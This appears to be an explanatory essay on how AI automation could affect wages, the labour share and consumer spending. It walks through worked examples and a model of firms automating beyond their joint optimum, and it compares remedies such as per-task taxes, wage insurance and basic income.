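Software is about 2% of US output. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%. They then suppose that AI does all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, and that this work accounts for a third of output. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by only 18%. With an elasticity of 0.75, it would more than triple, so the result depends heavily on the elasticity, which is hard to know in advance. They cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole.

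In the same example, workers initially receive about 67 of every 100 in income, half of it for cognitive work. After the change, cognitive work costs nothing, so nobody earns anything from it, including the owners of the AI. All income, now 118, comes from the remaining tasks and is split equally between labour and capital, so total wages are 59. Workers as a group lose only about an eighth of their income, even though AI now does half of the work they used to be paid for. But people in the remaining jobs earn far more than before, while the former office workers earn nothing until they find one of those jobs. The result requires competition to push the price of AI down to its cost.

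In the long run, the labour share rises towards 100% if a few per cent of tasks always need a person, and falls to zero if none do. This holds in two futures that Jones and Tonetti simulate. In one, machines keep improving relative to people at the average historical pace, and average income in 2060 is only 13% above its existing trend. In the other, all machines improve as fast as computers have, and growth approaches 10% a year by 2040.

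Critics of this work mostly object to its timing. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because automation will reach the weak links sooner than Jones expects. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take bottlenecks. AI's progress at office work in 2026 looks more like the computer scenario than the historical average. But people still do the jobs that Jones and Tonetti give as examples of weak links, such as rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

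### If AI can do every task

If machines can do everything, a worker can earn no more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. If an AI answers queries for 20 cents each, someone who answers 10 an hour can't earn more than $2 an hour. Whether that makes her poor depends on prices. If machines have also cut the price of everything she buys to a tenth of what it was, $2 buys what $20 used to.

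*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the models of this case. Most predict faster growth and a lower labour share. Wages are harder to predict because they depend on output, which grows rapidly, multiplied by the labour share, which shrinks rapidly. In a newer version of the paper, the effect on wages depends on returns to scale, natural resources and the direction of technical change.

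Natural resources matter because machines can't make everything cheaper. If 100 workers each produce one unit, regardless of how many others are working, adding 300 equally capable robots raises output from 100 to 400. The workers still earn 100, but their share drops from 100% to 25%. Now suppose the workers and robots all need land, and output is 10 times the square root of their combined number. Adding the robots then raises output from 100 to 200. But an extra worker now adds only about 0.25 units instead of 0.5, because the land is crowded, so total wages fall from 50 to 25. The other 175 goes to the owners of the land and the robots.

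Workers can gain from robots if a larger economy is more productive, for instance because it supports more specialised suppliers. Wages also depend on the direction of technical change, since research might make people more productive as well as machines. If each worker in the example without land produced two units instead of one, wages would double however many robots there were.

In Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's pessimistic baseline, summarised by Cunningham (2025), machines can do all work within 20 years, growth rises to about 18% a year and wages fall by about 85%. Wages collapse once there is enough automation that labour is no longer scarce. This scenario requires machines that can also do all physical work, which AI in late 2026 cannot do.

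Most of the models in Trammell and Korinek's review assume that everyone who wants a job has one, so workers lose income through lower pay. They note that this assumption may not hold if wages fall a long way. Workers could then lose income through unemployment, as they would with a minimum wage in Wicksell's example.

### What economists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers surveyed 69 leading economists, along with AI experts and skilled forecasters, about AI and the US economy for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The economists gave a 47% chance to a moderate scenario for 2030, in which AI completes five-day coding tasks and manages complex business roles, and robots do basic jobs at home. They gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario, in which AI can run a company as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly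 all industrial and household tasks faster than people.

Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected the economy to grow by only 3.5% a year in 2050. Labour force participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55%. The economists attributed about half of that fall to AI, equivalent to roughly 10 million jobs. They were very uncertain, with 80% ranges of 1% to 7% for growth and 45.5% to 61% for participation.

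AI's abilities at the end of 2026 make the coding part of the moderate scenario look likely well before 2030, though the robots are further behind. Evidence that AI is more capable might not change the economists' forecasts much, because disagreement about AI's capabilities accounts for only 5.2% of the variation in the forecasts, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Most of the rest comes from disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy.

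## How much would spending fall if wages fell?

The first worked example assumed that workers spend everything they earn and owners spend half. In practice, someone who loses a job can claim benefits, draw on savings or live on a partner's pay, so their spending falls by less than the lost wage, at least at first.

### After a job loss

Ganong and Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, used bank records to follow 182,000 US households that received unemployment benefits between 2014 and mid-2016. Their spending on nondurables, such as groceries, fuel and haircuts, fell by 6% when unemployment began and then by less than 1% a month while benefits lasted. When benefits ran out, usually after six months, it fell by another 12%, more than in all the earlier months combined. Households still out of work by then were spending about a fifth less than before the job loss.

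Many households on benefits did not cut back early to avoid the sudden drop in spending, even though they knew roughly when the payments would end. In Florida, where benefits lasted only four months, spending dropped after four months. In New Jersey, many people received their last pay cheque and first benefit payment in the same week, and they seem to have spent much of the extra money at once. Ganong and Noel's model fits the data if about a third of the households still unemployed when benefits end spend roughly what they receive.

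The income replacement rate is the share of a displaced worker's lost wage that a new job, benefits or other income makes up. US unemployment benefits typically replace about 45% of pay before tax. States cap the payments, so a well-paid office worker gets a smaller share. But well-paid workers tend to have more savings, and Ganong and Noel found that households with more savings cut their spending less. It's hard to say whether the smaller share or the larger savings would matter more for a laid-off programmer. The spending figures also leave out cars, furniture and other durable goods, which people can easily put off buying, so total spending probably fell further.

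### How long earnings stay low

Most people who lose a job find another, often at lower pay. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992) used Pennsylvania payroll records from 1974 to 1986 to compare displaced workers' earnings with those of similar people who kept their jobs. The displaced workers had been with the same employer for at least six years and left while it was shedding more than 30% of its workforce. Six years later, they still earned less than expected, by an amount equal to 25% of their old pay, and the gap had barely narrowed since the third year. Manufacturing workers who moved to another sector lost 38% of their earnings, while those who found another manufacturing job lost about 20%.

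*Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) uses Washington State records of hours and pay to separate the effect of shorter hours from that of lower hourly wages. It covers workers who lost long-held jobs between 2008 and 2010. In the first few months after losing their jobs, these workers earned about half as much as before, according to Equitable Growth's *The consequences of job displacement for U.S. workers* (2021). Nearly all of the first year's loss came from working fewer hours. After five years, they earned 16% less than the comparison group, and about 70% of that gap came from lower hourly wages.

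Workers lose more earnings when many people lose their jobs at once. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, added up men's lost earnings over the 20 years after a mass layoff, counting later years for less. The total was 1.4 years of former pay if unemployment was below 6% at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. A sudden wave of AI layoffs could therefore cost each worker more than the same number of layoffs spread over a decade.

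The reason for the job loss probably matters too. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) used the skills listed in online job adverts to measure how technology had changed each occupation. They attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. Workers lack the skills that new jobs in their old occupation require, so they move to occupations that pay less.

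Both state studies leave out anyone who went a whole calendar year without earnings in the state. In Pennsylvania, about a fifth of the long-serving workers who left their firms never earned anything there again, though some had retired or moved away. The losses of 16% and 25% therefore apply only to people who found work again. If AI left someone unable to find any job, they would lose their whole wage.

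More recent figures are somewhat worse for people who find new work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), 3.3 million Americans lost jobs between 2023 and 2025 that they had held for at least three years. By January 2026, 66% of them were working again, about the same as in the previous survey. But of those who had gone from one full-time job to another, only 49% earned at least as much as before, down from 62% two years earlier. The survey covers job losses of every kind, and AI may have had little to do with the change.

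### What owners do with an extra dollar

*Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending* (Beach, Gamber and Moran, 2025) estimates that US households spend about 65 cents of each extra dollar of income other than government transfers. This income includes dividends and interest as well as wages, so the figure for wages alone is probably higher. *Consumption Heterogeneity*, a study of Danish records, found that households with few liquid savings spend a much larger share of extra income. Martin (2024) reports that the bottom half of the US income distribution spent more than its income in 2022, so many American households have little room to save less.

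People spend far less of an increase in their wealth. Beach and colleagues estimate that the richest fifth of households by income spend 0.8 cents a year of each extra dollar of wealth, and everyone else 7.5 cents. For shares, which mostly belong to high earners, the estimate is just over 1 cent. *Wealth Heterogeneity and the Marginal Propensity to Consume out of Wealth* (Garbinti, Lamarche and Savignac, 2025) finds that wealthy households in Europe also spend a smaller share of extra wealth than other households do.

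These figures can't be compared directly with the 65 cents, because a wage is paid every year and a rise in wealth happens once. Suppose automation permanently raises a company's annual profit by $1, and investors value each dollar of annual profit at $20, making shareholders $20 richer. If they spend 0.8 cents a year for each dollar of added wealth, their annual spending rises by 16 cents. If they spend 2.7 cents, which is Beach and colleagues' estimate for all household wealth since 2012, it rises by 54 cents. So when a dollar of annual income moves from wages to profits, workers spend at least 65 cents less a year and owners spend between 16 and 54 cents more.

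That range is wide, and its ends are uncertain. Beach and colleagues inferred the 0.8 cents from 30 years of national data, and both share prices and spending rise when people expect good times. Owners may also treat dividends more like a salary than a rise in share prices, in which case they would spend more when companies pay their profits out.

### Does the top tenth do half the spending?

If rich households already did most of the spending, wage losses among other households might matter little to firms. Fox Business' *America's wealthiest households driving nearly half of consumer spending* reported a Moody's Analytics estimate that the top tenth of earners, with household incomes of about $250,000 or more, accounted for 49.7% of consumer spending. Moody's later changed how it allows for taxes, and its revised figure for 2025 is 45.8% (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). The government's Consumer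 Expenditure Survey put the top tenth's share at 22.9% in 2024. An experimental official series, which adjusts the survey to match total consumption in the national accounts, gives 25.7% for 2023, slightly less than in 2000 (Horwich, 2026, *Have U.S. consumers gone "K-shaped"?*).

Moody's infers each group's spending instead of measuring purchases. It estimates saving from data on assets and subtracts that from disposable income, so any error in income or saving becomes an error in spending. The economist Antoine Levy points out that the top tenth receives only 30% to 37% of income after taxes and transfers. Since these households also save more of their income than others, their share of spending should be lower still. The official survey probably understates their share, because it captures less than 60% of consumer spending and the richest households are the least willing to answer. A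 share of around 30% seems more likely than either estimate.

In *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*, Hoham and Yang used a version of Moody's method and found that the top fifth of earners did 57% of all spending between 2020 and mid-2025, up from 53% in the 1990s. But the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Distribution of Personal Income* puts the top fifth's share of pre-tax income at 52.7% in 2025. Since this group pays more tax and saves more than everyone else, it could hardly do 57% of the spending with that share of income. Hoham and Yang start from a Federal Reserve survey in which the top fifth receives about 60% of income, so much of the disagreement about shares of spending comes from disagreement about shares of income.

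High earners are also not necessarily owners. A household with an income of $250,000 may be two software engineers who live on their salaries and whose work AI can increasingly do. If AI cut the pay of households like this, the loss of sales would be larger because spending is concentrated among high earners.

### People who still have jobs

Layoffs can also reduce spending by people who keep their jobs. Some of them lose income. In Pennsylvania, the earnings of workers who stayed at shrinking firms fell behind those of similar workers elsewhere. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues likewise find in *Technology and Labor Displacement* that labour-saving technology predicts lower earnings for workers of all kinds. Other workers may keep their full pay but save more of it in case they are laid off too (precautionary saving). Far more people have jobs than lose them, so even a small increase in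 saving per worker could outweigh the spending cuts made by the unemployed.

*Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, a Banque de France analysis (Bigot and Espic, 2026), provides some evidence that fear of job loss reduces spending. Its statistical model includes the unemployment rate alongside income, credit and wealth, and unemployment made a significant difference to spending in the 2008 crisis and the pandemic. Fear of job loss would explain this, but so would other things that go wrong in a crisis.

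But the households Ganong and Noel studied failed to save even for a fall in income they knew was coming, so many people may not save for one that is merely possible. A New York Fed report, *Subjective Uncertainty and the Marginal Propensity to Consume*, found that people who are less certain of their future earnings spend more of an extra dollar, whereas the standard model predicts they would spend less. This finding doesn't measure how much they save in total, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the standard model's account of worried workers.

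### Rising share prices

AI could raise share prices while reducing wages, and shareholders would then spend more. In *How Much Is the Stock Market Boom Fueling Consumption?*, a July 2026 post on his blog Econbrowser, the economist Menzie Chinn cited Bigot and Espic for the claim that the stock market boom accounted for about half of US consumption in 2025. In November, EconoTimes' *AI Investment Pullback Could Slow U.S. Consumption Through Falling Stock Values* (2026) reported a later post in which Chinn attributed half of the *growth* in consumption to equity wealth.

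The later version is much closer to the original. Bigot and Espic write that consumption grew by 2.1% in 2025 and that rising household wealth accounted for around half of that growth, or about one percentage point. They fitted their model to data from 1990 to 2019 and applied it to 2025. They refer to household wealth as a whole, although share prices were rising fast and the model showed no separate short-term effect from house prices.

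Americans spend roughly $21 trillion a year, so one percentage point is a little over $200 billion. According to EconoTimes, Chinn says the estimate assumes that people spend 2.7 cents of each extra dollar of share wealth. At that rate, share wealth would have had to rise by about $8 trillion to add that much spending. But 2.7 cents is Beach and colleagues' figure for all wealth. Their figure for shares is just over 1 cent, which would have required a rise of around $20 trillion.

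Other estimates are lower. Oxford Economics' *US Consumers still riding the "wealth effect" coattails* (2025) attributes almost a third of the growth in spending since the pandemic began to gains in wealth. Goldman Sachs, as reported in investingLive's *Wealth effects flip from drag to boost for U.S. consumption* (2025), estimated that changes in wealth reduced annualised consumption growth by 0.2 percentage points in the second quarter of 2025 and added 0.3 points in the third. The consulting firm RSM (2026) calculates that each trillion dollars of share gains adds only about $8 billion of spending. Rising wealth supported consumption in 2025, but the estimate that it accounted for half of the growth is at the top of the range.

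Moody's figures are consistent with this. Fortune (2026) reports that, after inflation, spending by the top fifth grew by 4% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while everyone else's was flat. But these figures come from the same method that critics dispute.

Share prices also have to keep rising to keep adding to growth. If they level off, owners keep spending at the higher rate but don't increase it, and if they fall, owners cut back as displaced workers do. In Hoham and Yang's simulations, a rise in unemployment from 4% to 6% had only a small effect on consumption, partly because unemployed people received benefits. A year in which assets earned nothing, instead of the usual 4%, had a much larger effect. But the simulated rise in unemployment was like that of a mild recession, and AI could displace people for longer.

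### Two first-round estimates

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much spending would fall at first, before weaker sales led to further layoffs.

Suppose the labour share falls by 3 percentage points while output stays the same, so 3% of national income moves from wages to profits. Workers cut their spending by 65 cents for each dollar they lose, and owners spend 16 cents of each dollar they gain. Ignoring taxes, spending falls by 3 × (0.65 − 0.16), or about 1.5% of national income. Consumption is nearly 70% of the US economy, so this is about 2.1% of consumer spending. At the past year's pace, the US labour share would take more than three years to fall 3 points.

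The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Summary for September 4 2026* gives an unemployment rate of 4.1% for August, or 7.0 million people. A 5-point rise would add about 8.5 million more. If each belonged to a different household, about 6% of US households would be affected. If these households used to spend the average amount, and spent 8% less while receiving benefits and 20% less afterwards, consumer spending would fall by 0.5% at first and by 1.2% once benefits ran out.

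| Change | Assumption | Fall in consumer spending |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share down 3 points | Workers cut 65 cents per dollar lost, owners spend 16 cents per dollar gained | 2.1% |
| | Workers cut 90 cents instead | 3.2% |
| | Owners spend 54 cents instead | 0.5% |
| Unemployment up 5 points | New unemployed all on benefits | 0.5% |
| | Benefits have run out | 1.2% |
| | Benefits have run out, and owners spend 16 cents of each dollar saved on wages | 0.6% |
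| | Benefits have run out, and all other households spend 2% less out of fear | 3.1% |
| | Unemployed workers cut 65 cents per dollar of lost wages | 2.4% |

If the labour share falls, the drop in spending depends most on how much owners spend. Raising that from 16 to 54 cents per dollar removes about three quarters of the drop. If unemployment rises, the largest unknown is how everyone else reacts, since a 2% cut by people who still have jobs reduces total spending by more than all the cuts made by the unemployed.

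The 65-cent estimate in the last row is twice the one from bank records, even though both describe the same job losses. The bank records cover the first months of unemployment, when people can still use savings, and leave out durable goods. The 65-cent estimate comes from the long-run relationship between income and spending, so it is probably the better guide if AI displaces people permanently.

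The first estimate also depends on output staying the same. If AI instead raised output from 100 to 106 while the labour share fell from 53% to 50%, total wages would stay at 53 and workers would have no reason to cut their spending. Profits could rise by 6, but owners would spend only about 1 of that, leaving firms with 5 more to sell than households want to buy. Sales would rise, but the shortfall would be more than three times the 1.5 in the first estimate. Lower interest rates might close this gap, but probably by encouraging firms to invest. *Household Consumption Does Not Respond Directly to Interest Rates* (Crawley and Gamber, 2025) finds no evidence that rate changes directly affect household spending.

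## Why would firms automate if it cuts their own sales?

When a firm replaces staff with AI, it loses very few of its own customers, because the people it lays off did most of their shopping elsewhere. Other firms lose most of those sales. Economists call this loss a demand externality. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas calculate how far this externality could push firms to automate beyond the point that is best for their own profits.

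### One firm's decision

The model describes an industry of *N* identical firms. A person does a task for a wage *w* and AI does it for *c*, so a firm saves *s* = *w* − *c* on each task it automates. The firm also has to pay to integrate AI into its business. It starts with the easiest tasks, and once it has automated a share α of its tasks, integrating the next one costs *k*α.

A worker who loses a wage of *w* recovers a fraction η of it, the income replacement rate. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's product. Each automated task therefore removes

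*l* = λ(1 − η)*w*

from the industry's sales. The firms share those sales equally, so the firm that automated the task loses only *l*/*N*.

A firm keeps automating until integrating the next task would cost as much as the task brings in, which happens when *k*α = *s* − *l*/*N*. If the firms could agree on one rate to maximise their joint profit, they would subtract all of *l* rather than *l*/*N*.

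- The rate each firm chooses is (*s* − *l*/*N*)/*k*.
- The rate that maximises joint profit is (*s* − *l*)/*k*.
- The gap between them is *l*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*.

(Neither rate can be below zero or above 100%.)

One example in the paper has seven firms, a wage of 1, AI that costs 0.3 per task, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3 and *k* = 1. Automating a task saves a firm 0.7 and removes 0.35 of spending. The seven firms share that loss equally, so the firm that automates bears only 0.05. Each firm therefore automates 65% of its tasks, although 35% would maximise their joint profit. A monopolist would choose 35% because it would bear the whole loss. Each firm would automate 52.5% if there were two firms and 70% if there were very many, so in this model more competition leads to more excess automation.

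The table shows what happens to each firm if each of the seven firms has 100 tasks and all automate equally. Workers' income includes any income that displaced workers recover.

| Tasks automated | Saved by using AI | Integration cost | Lost sales | Change in profit | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 35 | 24.5 | 6.1 | 12.3 | +6.1 | 75.5 |
| 65 | 45.5 | 21.1 | 22.8 | +1.6 | 54.5 |
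| 100 | 70 | 50 | 35 | −15 | 30 |

At the 65% rate, competition costs the firms almost three quarters of the profit they could have gained, but they still earn more than they did before anyone automated. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that the trap harms owners as well as workers, they are comparing it with the 35% rate, not with a world without AI.

Firms can't avoid the problem just by foreseeing it. Suppose all seven are at 65% automation and one cuts back to 35%. It gives up 21 in savings, avoids 15 in integration costs and regains 1.5 in sales, so it is 4.5 worse off. The other six regain 9 in sales between them.

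The other firms' choices do not affect this calculation. Their layoffs reduce a firm's sales whether or not it automates, so its best automation rate is 65% in both busy and depressed markets. In this model, weak demand therefore makes automation less rewarding for everyone, but it neither slows automation nor starts a spiral.

### When every firm ends up worse off

The firms end up poorer than if nobody had automated only if AI is fairly expensive. In the simplest case, with no integration costs, each firm automates either everything or nothing. If all of them automate, each gains *s* and loses *l* on every task, so they lose overall only if *s* is smaller than *l*. With a wage of 1 and *l* = 0.35, AI must cost more than 65% of the wage for that to happen.

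Suppose automating a task costs 80% of a worker's wage for it. If the wage is 1 per task, automating 100 tasks saves a firm 20 and removes 35 from the industry's sales, or 5 from each of the seven firms.

| Change in one firm's profit | The other six keep their staff | The other six automate |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its staff | 0 | −30 |
| It automates | +15 | −15 |

Automating leaves the firm 15 better off in either column, so all seven firms automate and each loses 15. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because all the firms would be better off if none automated, but each does better by automating. The dilemma disappears if AI costs 30% of the wage instead, because every firm then gains 35 when all of them automate.

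Integration costs make a loss more likely, because firms spend money on difficult tasks that are barely worth automating. With *k* = 1, profits fall below their starting point whenever AI costs between 35% and 95% of the wage. The paper's illustration uses 30%, just below that range. If AI cost 40% of the wage, firms would automate 55% of their tasks and each would lose 1.4. If it cost 10%, they would automate 85% and each would gain 10.6.

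The trap is worst for owners when AI is only somewhat cheaper than people, as with the so-so automation that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe. If AI keeps getting cheaper, owners should do better from automation despite the demand externality, but workers will not.

### Whose customers are they?

In the illustration, workers spend half of their income on the product of their own industry, which is true of hardly any real industry. Block, a payments company, cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and its chief executive said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. Even if those people had stopped spending, sales at Block and its competitors would barely have fallen. If workers in the illustration spent 1% of their income in their own industry, firms would automate 69.9% of tasks, slightly more than the 69.3% that would maximise the industry's profit.

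Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think a model of one industry understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others. These losses would add up across the economy. But an industry's firms would then have almost no reason to limit automation, even if they could all agree to, because other industries would get nearly all the benefit.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for evidence in industries where profits fall as layoffs rise, starting with customer support, software services and banks' back offices. These seem like poor places to look because the workers losing their jobs were never these industries' main customers. Falling profits at shops and restaurants in areas where many of these workers live would be better evidence.

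It makes more sense to treat the "industry" as everything households buy. Workers might then plausibly spend 65 cents of each dollar on it, as in Beach and colleagues' estimate. Owners buy groceries and holidays too, but the basic model assumes they spend nothing. In an extension where owners spend half of their profits in the industry, the automation rate firms choose falls only from 65% to 61%, and the rate that maximises joint profit stays at 35%. Owners' spending is spread across all the firms, so each firm still gets back only a small part of the spending its own decision adds or removes.

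Without integration costs, automation would stop reducing total sales once owners spent at least *l*/*s* of their profits. If workers spend 65 cents of each dollar and the other numbers stay the same, owners would have to spend 65 cents too. At the 16 to 54 cents estimated in the previous section, owners' spending alone would not make up for all the lost sales.

### A price that always falls far enough

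In this model, firms' revenue falls only because prices fall. Every firm produces as much as before, and the price drops until customers buy all of it. Suppose each firm used to sell its output for 200. After automating 65% of its tasks, it sells the same output for about 177, or 11% less.

Customers whose incomes have not changed now get about 13% more for their money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the effect of excess automation a deadweight loss, meaning a loss that is no one else's gain. But they add up profits and workers' incomes in money terms, which leaves out what customers gain from lower prices. Part of what they count as waste in the basic model is therefore a transfer from firms to customers. They acknowledge in a later section on more productive AI that their measure understates gains in real consumption.

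The same assumption also makes the effects in the model milder than in the worked example at the start, where prices did not move and output fell from 100 to 80. In the model, no firm has idle machines, and none lays off workers because it can't sell what it makes. If prices are slow to fall, the lost spending would also reduce output and employment, and customers would not get the compensating benefit of lower prices.

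### Lower wages, new firms and better AI

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test whether other changes in the economy would remove the externality.

If wages fall, as in Wicksell's example, firms save less by automating. If the wage in the illustration fell from 1 to 0.8, firms would automate 46% of tasks instead of 65%, and the gap would narrow from 30 percentage points to 24. The gap would close completely only if the wage fell close to 0.3, the cost of AI, so that automating no longer saved firms money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this cure "Pyrrhic" because people would keep their jobs but earn little more than AI would cost.

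New firms don't solve the problem either, and free entry can make excess automation worse, because with more firms each one bears a smaller share of the lost sales. There is one exception, when the prospect of automation keeps a new firm out. Suppose there are no integration costs, and automating a task saves 0.2 but removes 0.5 from the industry's sales. With two firms, each would lose 0.25 in sales per task it automated, more than the 0.2 it would save, so neither automates. A third firm would reduce that loss to 0.17, so all three would automate and profits would fall. If the third firm can foresee this and its profit would not cover the cost of entering, it stays out, and the two existing firms earn more than they would have if it had entered.

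**Better AI** widens the gap if it raises output. A firm whose AI produces more per task can take sales from its rivals, which gives it another reason to automate. But when every firm does the same, nobody's share of sales changes. If AI produced 10% more per task than a person, and each firm started with sales of 200, firms would automate about 79% of tasks instead of 65%. Their profits would end up 3.4 below the starting point instead of 1.6 above it, while customers would get 8% more goods for less money.

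Cheaper AI is still good for owners, as found earlier, because firms keep the savings even if all their rivals have them too. Extra output, by contrast, lowers the price, and this model assumes that total spending on the product does not rise to compensate. That is a strong assumption, because people usually buy more of something when it gets cheaper, and some of the extra spending could come from other industries.

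The model also treats all firms as identical, though few real firms are. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) adds a second loss, which is that firms lose some of their own capability when they automate. This changes neither the automation rates nor the tax that would correct them if all firms are alike, but the total loss is larger if some firms automate more than others.

### Firms that pay for AI by use

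A firm's best choice could depend on what other firms do if people and AI have different kinds of costs. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) looks at local service firms such as law practices and design studios. A team of specialists earns the firm a better margin on each sale, but its salaries are a fixed cost. AI earns a lower margin, but the firm pays for it only when there is work to do.

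Suppose a team costs a firm 20 a year in salaries. After paying for AI, but before salaries, the firm has 90% of its sales left with the team and 70% without it, so the team is worth having if sales are above 100. If every firm keeps its team, the teams' spending brings each firm's sales to 105 and its profit to 74.5. If every firm automates, local spending falls by half of the lost salaries, and each firm's sales fall to 95 and its profit to 66.5. A single firm that then rebuilt its team while its sales stayed at 95 would earn only 65.5.

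Both outcomes are stable, although every firm earns more in the first. Keeping the staff is the right choice for a single firm here as long as other firms do the same, whereas in the example without integration costs it was always a mistake. Starting from the same number of surviving teams, firms therefore rebuild if they expect sales to grow and automate if they expect them to shrink.

Local ownership of the firms may not help, because an automated firm pays more of the revenue from each sale to an AI supplier outside the region. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model requires a lasting tax, but Banerjee and Wang propose a temporary payment from automated firms to firms that keep their teams. This payment costs the government nothing and stops once enough teams are back.

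Their result fits a town better than a country. A town has the same interest rate as everywhere else, and the money its firms pay to a distant AI company leaves the town. In the country as a whole, the AI company's revenue is somebody's income, so demand again depends on what the recipients do with it.

### Could the lost spending return elsewhere?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply to several objections about the wider economy, including that owners would spend the money that workers lost. They answer that rich owners already have the everyday goods they want, so extra income goes into luxuries, savings and financial assets. Mass-market firms could try to sell to these owners instead, but their factories, brands and distribution networks suit their present customers and take years to change.

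This defence is reasonable, but it supports a narrower claim. If owners buy boats with money that workers would have spent on groceries, supermarkets lose sales and boatyards gain them. Other firms' layoffs would hurt supermarkets, but total profits need not fall. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also accept that there would be no case for a corrective tax if interest rates could fall far enough for other spending to replace what was lost.

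Automation could still leave households poorer in an economy where firms have no trouble selling their output. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models an economy where prices adjust freely and households save in case they lose their skills. In one scenario, automation makes old equipment obsolete, pushes workers into lower-skilled jobs and benefits only a few owners. Consumption and the capital stock end up lower than without automation. In another, the productivity gains are larger and more people own a share of them, and both end up higher. Bayraktar's rough comparison with US data places the current economy near the boundary between the two.

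The bad scenario is meant as a stress test, and its outcome depends on assumptions that are hard to check. When Bayraktar reverses the assumption about skills, so that AI helps workers move up in skill, consumption and output rise substantially at the same level of automation.

### Which policies change the decision?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assess six remedies by whether they close the gap between the two rates. They start from the firm's decision whether to automate the next task, which depends only on *s*, *l*/*N* and the integration cost. A policy that changes none of these can't change how much the firm automates, however much money it transfers.

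A per-task tax does change them. The firm already bears *l*/*N*, so the right tax is the rest of the loss, *l*(1 − 1/*N*), or 0.30 in the illustration. Automating a task then saves 0.40 instead of 0.70, and each firm stops at 35%. This is a Pigouvian tax, which, like a tax on pollution, charges people for the harm they do to others.

A 25% profit tax leaves the automation rate at 65% because it doesn't change which tasks are profitable to automate. With or without the tax, a firm automates until the last task adds almost nothing to its profit.

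A universal basic income doesn't change the rate either if everyone gets the same payment whether or not they have lost a job, because it raises sales equally for firms that automate and firms that don't. If higher profits then attract new firms, the gap could widen. But payments that go only to displaced workers, such as wage insurance, reduce *l* by raising the income replacement rate.

Retraining works in the same way. If displaced workers recovered 60% of their old pay instead of 30%, the gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 17. Firms would automate slightly more, 67% of tasks, but the rate that maximises joint profit would rise from 35% to 50%. Retraining helps by making automation less harmful to sales. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, *l* would be negative, and firms would automate too little.

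Giving workers a share of the profits also narrows the gap, but only a little. Even if workers received all the profits, firms in the illustration would still automate 61% of tasks. No firm would share its profits voluntarily, because only about 7 cents of each dollar it shared would come back to it as sales.

Agreements between firms tend to break down. If four of the seven firms agreed to maximise their combined profit, they would automate 50% of their tasks, and each would gain 2.8 instead of 1.6. But the three outside the agreement would gain 4.6 each, and a member that secretly went back to automating 65% would gain 3.9. Firms also can't easily see how much of a rival's work AI does.

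| Remedy | Rate firms choose | Rate that maximises joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Tax of 0.30 per automated task | 35% | 35% |
| Profit tax | 65% | 35% |
| Equal basic income for everyone | 65% | 35% |
| Displaced workers recover 60% of pay | 67% | 50% |
| Workers receive all profits | 61% | 35% |

The tax is worse for owners than this ranking implies. In the illustration, each firm would pay 10.5 in tax, which is more than the 4.5 it gains from the lower rate of automation. It would be better off with the tax only if the government returned the money to firms, and displaced workers would then get none of it. If the government gave the 10.5 to displaced workers, and they spent half of it in the industry, each firm would gain 0.9, compared with 1.6 without any tax. Workers' income would be 86 instead of 54.5. That may be a very good trade, but owners would have some reason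 to oppose it.

The government would also have to measure how much each firm automates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records and firms' purchases of AI. They warn that a country acting alone might drive the work abroad, which was also Ricardo's reason for not discouraging machinery.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers two practical designs, a payroll-type tax and a tax on companies' use of AI. Both address the problem that an employer who replaces a person with AI stops paying payroll tax on that job, which makes AI cheaper for the employer than for society and reduces revenue for programmes that support workers. The paper also raises a concern about a general profit tax, different from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's, that it would fall on profits unrelated to AI.

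### When nearly all work is automated

The ranking changes once AI is so cheap and easy to use that firms would automate everything even if they acted together. In the illustration, this happens if *k* falls from 1 to 0.2. The tax of 0.30 would then raise money without changing any firm's decision, because full automation is most profitable for the firms both jointly and separately. Each firm gains 25, and workers' income falls from 100 to 30.

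Workers have still lost their incomes, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend taxing profits to pay everyone a basic income. A profit tax doesn't affect firms' decisions to automate, so it can't correct excess automation, but it can raise this money without distorting those decisions. The basic income supports both households and sales, although an industry's firms get back only the part that people spend in that industry.

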